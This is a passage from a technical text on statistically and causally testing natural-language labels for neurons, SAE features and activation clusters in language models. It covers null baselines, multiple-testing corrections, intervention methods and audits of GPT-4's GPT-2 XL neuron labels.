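The value $p$ estimates how often a label with no special connection to the cluster would score at least as well as the real one. If 3 of 99 replacement labels match or beat the real label, $p$ is $(3+1)/(99+1)$, or 0.04. The added 1 counts the real label as one of the possible assignments, so $p$ can never be zero. With $B$ replacements, the smallest possible value is $1/(1+B)$, so ten replacements can't give a $p$ below 0.09.

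The choice of replacement labels matters as much as the choice of non-members does in other tests. ChatGPT's label "Actions/Events in News Articles" for BERT's cluster of third-person verbs would easily outscore "decimal numbers", but perhaps not a label written for a cluster of past-tense verbs. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling only among words of the same length, so that a difference in length can't explain why the real assignment scores higher. A researcher could likewise shuffle labels only among sibling or nearby clusters.

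Shuffling doesn't replace a random network as a baseline. In one comparison in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, even an untrained network scored higher with the real assignment than with any of the shuffled ones. Heap and colleagues' results would lead one to expect the same, since the label about "papers" should beat nearly all other labels on its own feature even though the network was random.

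Another null baseline is to keep the scorer's answers and shuffle which test examples count as members of the cluster. This requires no further calls to a language model, so a researcher can run thousands of shuffles. But it only tests whether the answers are related to membership at all, so a label that is much too broad will pass if the non-members are easy to tell apart from the members.

### Six hundred tests at once

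If 600 labels are all meaningless and a researcher tests each one at the 0.05 level, about 30 will pass by chance:

$$600\times 0.05=30$$

If the tests are independent, the number of labels that pass will usually be between 20 and 40, and the chance that none passes is practically zero. For the 39,000 labels in the *Transformers Concept Net*, the same calculation gives 1,950 passes. A paper could therefore list several pages of labels that each passed a test, even if all of them were meaningless.

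In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of SAE features, two of more than 30 uncorrected tests had a p-value below 0.05. The paper notes that this is what one would expect if there were no effects, and its main text reports corrected counts.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 600 labels, each would need a p-value below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. Shuffling the labels can't produce a p-value that small, because each cluster has only 599 other labels to compare with, so the smallest possible value is 1/600, or about 0.0017.

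The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more practical. It limits the expected share of false passes among all the labels that pass. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false passes that the researcher will tolerate. The labels with the $k$ smallest p-values pass. With 600 labels, $q = 0.05$ and a smallest possible p-value of 1/600, at least 20 labels must beat all 599 others before any can pass. That is a realistic demand if many of the labels are good. The basic guarantee assumes independent tests or a benign form of dependence, and tests that reuse the same labels may not quite meet that condition.

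A label that beats the null baseline can still be poor. With enough test examples, a label with a balanced accuracy of only 0.55 can beat nearly every shuffled label. Researchers should report how far the real score lies above the average shuffled score, along with the p-value.

### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Because they tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, they found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this study and argues that interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of a system even when nothing in the system matches them.

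The paper's example uses film reviews and a BERT with random weights. It correlates many components of BERT's activations with whether a review is positive, and some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove these, but it would not remove a second result, in which a simple classifier trained on the same activations predicts sentiment better than guessing. The classifier can do this because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information survives random processing.

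To separate this from what a network has learned, the paper compares classifiers trained on the real BERT with classifiers trained on 100 random versions, using the permutation formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. On sentiment, every layer of the real BERT did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already available in the token embeddings. Likewise, a label that scores no better than it would with a random network may still describe the cluster correctly, but its score isn't evidence of learning.

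*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which occur with labels:

- **Estimation error:** The result changes with the sample. Label scores did so when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples.
- **Misspecification:** No explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when no short phrase can describe a cluster.
- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. "Hyphenated" and "Tennis Scores" can both fit every word that a labeller has seen.
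- **Mismatch:** The researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by presenting a predictive score as evidence that the network uses a concept.

Corrections and larger samples help with estimation error, and null baselines help with mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, with an average error of

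$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D(\text{true answer to }q,\ \text{answer from }e)\bigr]$$

where $q$ is a question and $D$ measures how wrong the answer is. For a cluster label, each question could be whether a particular word belongs to the cluster, and $D$ would be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. If the questions cover only tennis scores and ordinary nouns, "hyphenated" and "Tennis Scores" tie. Adding other hyphenated words breaks the tie, which is another argument for hard negatives. More questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer everything correctly.

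Researchers can follow the paper's recommendations without using the formal notation. They should state what they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should report how much error remains, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how results vary across seeds and datasets. They should also test against an explicit null and say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

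Not all of the suggested null baselines work for clusters. Randomly rotating the activation space gives a useful baseline for neuron labels because it mixes the neurons together. But rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so Ward's method would return the same clusters. Randomised or partly trained networks are better choices for clusters.

The cost is manageable for a single layer. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05 on a summary such as the average label score. With 600 clusters in each network, that requires 12,000 more labels. Writing these labels and scoring them by detection would cost about $73 at the prices Paulo and colleagues gave for SAE features, plus the computing time for running the networks and clustering their activations.

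*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues against counting on better methods to remove the problem without these statistics, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a classifier may be, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them. A researcher who reads labels only to decide which clusters to examine doesn't need a baseline for each one. The exemption no longer applies if the researcher counts those labels and presents the total as evidence of what the network has learned.

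## Testing whether the network uses what the label names

Held-out examples and null baselines can show that a label matches a pattern in the activations, but not that the network uses that pattern. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* distinguishes information a network encodes from information it uses, and only an intervention can test whether the network uses the information.

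### Unused and correlated properties

Suppose that everything a network does after a certain layer depends on the activation $x$ only through one weighted sum, $w\cdot x$. If the activation also stores a property along a direction $u$ at right angles to $w$, then for any amount $c$

$$w\cdot(x+cu)=w\cdot x$$

A clustering algorithm could group words by this property, and a label naming it could predict cluster membership perfectly, even though the property would have no effect on the output. The later layers of a real network depend on much more than one sum, but they can still be unaffected by some of what an activation contains.

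The network may use a different property that usually occurs with the named one. For example, GPT-4 gave one neuron in GPT-2 XL a label about days of the week. The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it was inactive on some day names that didn't follow "on". In a corpus where "on" came before every day name and never before a website, the label would have matched the neuron's activity without error.

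### Removing, adding and swapping

In every intervention, the researcher runs the network on a text up to a chosen layer, changes one or more activations there, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of a normal run. In the formulas below, $u$ is a direction of length 1.

**Removing a direction** takes away the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

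To test an SAE feature, Paulo and colleagues set it to zero, decode, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error, which removes only that feature's contribution. If the network's output doesn't change, the later layers may not use the feature's direction, or they may get the same information from elsewhere.

**Adding a direction**, or steering, gives $x'=x+\alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researcher checks whether the output moves towards what the label names. A weak push may do nothing, while a strong one can make the network repeat the same few words, which are then very easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same strength, measured by the effect on the network's next-token probabilities:

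$$D_{KL}=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without steering and $p'(t)$ is its probability with steering. They average this over many prompts and adjust $\alpha$ until the average is within about 10% of a target.

**Swapping activations** uses two texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with a neuron labelled as representing years:

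1. Run the network on "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's value.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the saved one.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the network should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

To swap only the part of an activation that lies along a direction, with $x_s$ from the first text and $x_b$ from the second, the researcher computes

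$$x_b'=x_b+\bigl((x_s-x_b)\cdot u\bigr)\,u$$

Swapping is the strictest of the three because the researcher knows the right answer in advance, so nobody has to judge whether the output sounds more like the label.

### Turning a cluster into something to change

The simplest direction for a cluster is the mean of its members minus the mean of all activations, $\mu_C-\mu$. Without the subtraction, the direction would include whatever all activations in the layer have in common.

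The mean discards the cluster's shape, so it may be a poor summary of irregular clusters like BERT's. It also combines every property the cluster's members share. Removing the mean direction of the cluster of German footballers' first names would disturb nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence at once, so if the output changed, the researcher wouldn't know which property was responsible.

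The alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that separates members from non-members, and use its weights as the direction. In linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, the weights are

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C-\mu_{\text{rest}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the non-members and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within the two groups. The formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. That makes for a good classifier, but the later layers need not read the activation in the same way.

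A researcher can avoid choosing a direction by swapping whole activations between members and non-members of the cluster. But this replaces everything the activation contains about the word, so an effect would be only weak evidence that the network uses what the label names.

The choice of layer can also make an intervention pointless. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so changing a word's activation after the last layer can affect the output only at that word's position. The BERT clusters labelled by Dalvi and colleagues' annotators all come from the last layer. If a sentiment classifier uses only the activation of the marker at the start of the text, changing the other words' last-layer activations can't alter its prediction. Testing the other words' influence would require clusters from an earlier layer.

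### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's neuron labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, applied both kinds of test to OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the observational test, the researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence containing each word or phrase. To find activity that the label didn't cover, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the label.

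Of the texts that fitted a label, 64% activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the activating texts fitted the label (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. The labels carried information but were wrong too often to rely on, even though they were in the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own score.

Some of the mistakes were systematic. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" responded about as strongly to words for big or major changes. Among 100 labels that had missed some activity, the researchers found at least six whose neurons also responded to the opposite of what the label named.

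Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score well in simulation. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five of the neuron's strongest passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages will reveal the mistake only about 0.5% of the time.

For the intervention test, the researchers grouped neurons whose labels named the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. They wrote two tasks per concept that GPT-2 XL could solve reliably, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task they made 256 random pairs of texts and swapped neuron values between the texts in each pair. The score was the share of pairs in which the network gave the answer belonging to the text that supplied the values.

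They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons and compared three ways of choosing which to swap first:

- **By label:** neurons with the highest-scoring labels for the concept.
- **By activity:** neurons that were most active on the concept's words and least active on other words.
- **At random.**

For deciding which neurons to edit, choosing by activity worked far better than choosing by label or at random. On most tasks, choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random. Labels about numbers were the only exception, and even these did much worse than choosing by activity.

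A labelled neuron may still matter despite this result. A neuron that responds to numbers might matter for dates or prices but not for converting miles, and other neurons may carry the same information. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the behaviour as predicted. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons chosen by activity produced 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. They conclude that single neurons are probably the wrong unit to study.

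In a further experiment, the researchers trained a probe on 16 neurons with similar labels to predict which texts fitted the label. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on 16 random neurons. A probe can therefore extract a concept from almost any sizeable set of neurons, so its success is weak evidence that those neurons have a special role.

The wording of the labels also caused problems. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say which texts fit a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations.

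The audit covered one network from 2019 and labels from 2023, so its error rates are weak evidence about current labellers. The distinction it drew has lasted, but relatively few researchers test for it. In their October 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that score labels by simulation and three that use interventions or steering. They also see a growing demand for causal tests.

### Labels based on the output

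*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem is the evidence given to the labeller. One feature in the paper is active on texts about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it makes the network more likely to write about war. Both facts are needed to infer that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A labeller given only the activating texts is unlikely to mention war.

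The researchers propose two ways of showing the labeller what a feature promotes. The first, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction $v$ and applies the network's own last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ then produces the scores. Computing them takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The labeller, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. VocabProj shows which tokens the direction would promote if it reached the output unchanged, but it doesn't intervene on the network. The assumption that the direction reaches the output unchanged is less realistic for early layers, and the labels are worse there.

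The second method, TokenChange, does intervene. The researchers run the network on 32 random passages of 32 tokens and record the score of every possible next token. They then hold the feature at a high value, run the passages again and average the changes in the scores. The labeller receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from activating texts, in two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the feature while the network continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then read the label and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would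 be right a third of the time.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the output test. Margins of error are between one and three points.

| Evidence given to the labeller | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
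| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Three separate labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

For the Gemma features and the Llama neurons, labels from both output-based methods did better than the ordinary labels from activating texts on the output test and worse on the input test. The ordinary labels for the neurons scored 36.9% on the output test, hardly better than guessing. But for the Llama SAE features, TokenChange only equalled the ordinary labels on the output test, and VocabProj did worse.

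Combining the evidence is safer, since it usually did well on both tests. Joining three labels may also help simply because a longer label gives the judge more to match. The output test was also fairly easy, because the other two sets of texts came from random features, which, like random non-members in a detection test, rarely resemble the right answer. A test against features with similar labels would better show whether the wording is precise.

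Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the input and output labels of 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. In another 23%, the output label was more general than the input label. In the remaining 13%, the two labels had no clear relation, even though each had passed a test.

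The output-based evidence also helped to find inputs for "dead" features, which had never been active in the catalogue's text sample. With prompts based on these tokens and labels, the researchers activated 62% of the dead features they tried in SAEs trained on the activations passed between layers, and 9.1% in SAEs trained on the feed-forward parts. But they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and 73% of the features they activated responded to a start marker followed by a single token, so these results are only weak evidence that the labels were accurate.

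Both methods need only a direction, so a researcher could also apply them to a cluster's mean or probe direction. They can't easily describe properties that no token expresses, such as a word's position in the sentence.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues used steering to score labels. They took 40 passages that activated an SAE feature and cut each one off at the first token where the feature was active. They gave ten of these to the labeller, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the next tokens whose probabilities rose most when they strengthened the feature. The network being studied continued each of the other 30 twice, once with the feature strengthened and once without, writing up to eight tokens each time.

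A scorer then read each text and calculated how probable the label was as a description of it. If $z$ is the label, $i$ a text written with the intervention and $g$ a text written without it, the score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z\mid i)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z\mid g)\bigr]$$

For example, if the label's average log-probability is −8 for normal texts and −6 for steered ones, $S$ is 2, so the label is about seven times as probable after steering. A label that fits both kinds of text equally well scores 0, even if it sounds accurate.

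At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features of the trained SAE scored higher than features of a random SAE, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features. The score therefore measures more than the scorer's tendency to accept any phrase. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe, including the feature that promotes words about reputation. But each feature had two labels, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects and scored by intervention. The comparison therefore shows that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. It doesn't show that labels with good fuzzing scores are wrong about effects.

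### When interventions mislead

An intervention can create an activation that the network never produces by itself. If members of a cluster have values between 3 and 8 along its direction, steering to 40 may change the output only because the later layers can't handle such a value. Choosing the steering strength by its effect on the output, as Paulo and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't ensure that the activation is normal. Removal sets the value to zero, which is also abnormal if every word in the corpus has a value above zero. The researcher can reduce the risk by using the corpus average or values from real texts instead. Even then, the new value may never occur with the rest of the activation.

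An intervention with no visible effect is also hard to interpret, because the test may be too insensitive. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* addresses this problem for a method that attributes a sentiment classification to particular SAE features. The researchers made pairs of sentences whose difference in sentiment had a known cause, for example by deleting the only word that expressed sentiment. They first checked whether the network's output moved in the expected direction, then whether the method identified the features that had changed, and only then whether its scores matched the effects of removing features. A researcher testing clusters could start with similar pairs. If the output doesn't differ even within these pairs, the researcher can't learn much from removing a cluster's direction.

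Low scores can also result from the type of feature. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's feed-forward part. They used FADE's faithfulness score, which measures how far steering a feature moves the output towards the concept in its label. In four layers of Gemma 2 2B, no labelling method averaged more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that similar concepts are spread over many layers and features, so changing one feature rarely has much effect. They propose intervening on whole circuits, which are groups of components that work together.

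Steering tests usually use a language model to judge the steered texts, which carries the same risk of bias as other automatic scores. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini both wrote the labels and judged the steered texts, as did Llama 3.1 8B in Paulo and colleagues' study. This matters less for comparing labelling methods, since the same model wrote all the labels within each study, but it could raise the scores overall. Researchers can avoid using a judge by choosing tasks with a right answer, like the one about years, or by counting how often a classifier's output changes.

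Even a clear effect may not support the wording of the label. Suppose a cluster in an earlier layer of BERT contains verbs like "wins" and "says", and could be labelled either "third-person singular present verbs" or "actions in the news". A researcher could take pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, such as "She wins" and "She won", and swap the part of the verb's activation that lies along the cluster's direction. If the first label is right, this should change BERT's prediction for a hidden time word, for example from "today" to "yesterday". The researcher could also make the swap in pairs such as "She wins" and "She sleeps", where the tense is the same but only one verb is likely to appear in the news. If this changes BERT's predictions about the topic, that favours the second label. Swapping along random directions would show how much change to expect from any disturbance of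 that size.

The network may not use the cluster itself as a unit. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that grouping a feature's activating texts by their embeddings ignores what caused the activation. They instead group texts in which the same earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. These groups are based on the network's computation, but they would still need a causal test because the contributions are calculated without intervening on the network.

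The network may store the tense, number and topic of verbs along separate directions that run through many clusters. A cluster of verbs would then be a region where certain values of all three occur together, and no part of the network would need to represent the cluster as a whole. The cluster's label could still describe every member correctly and predict new members well.
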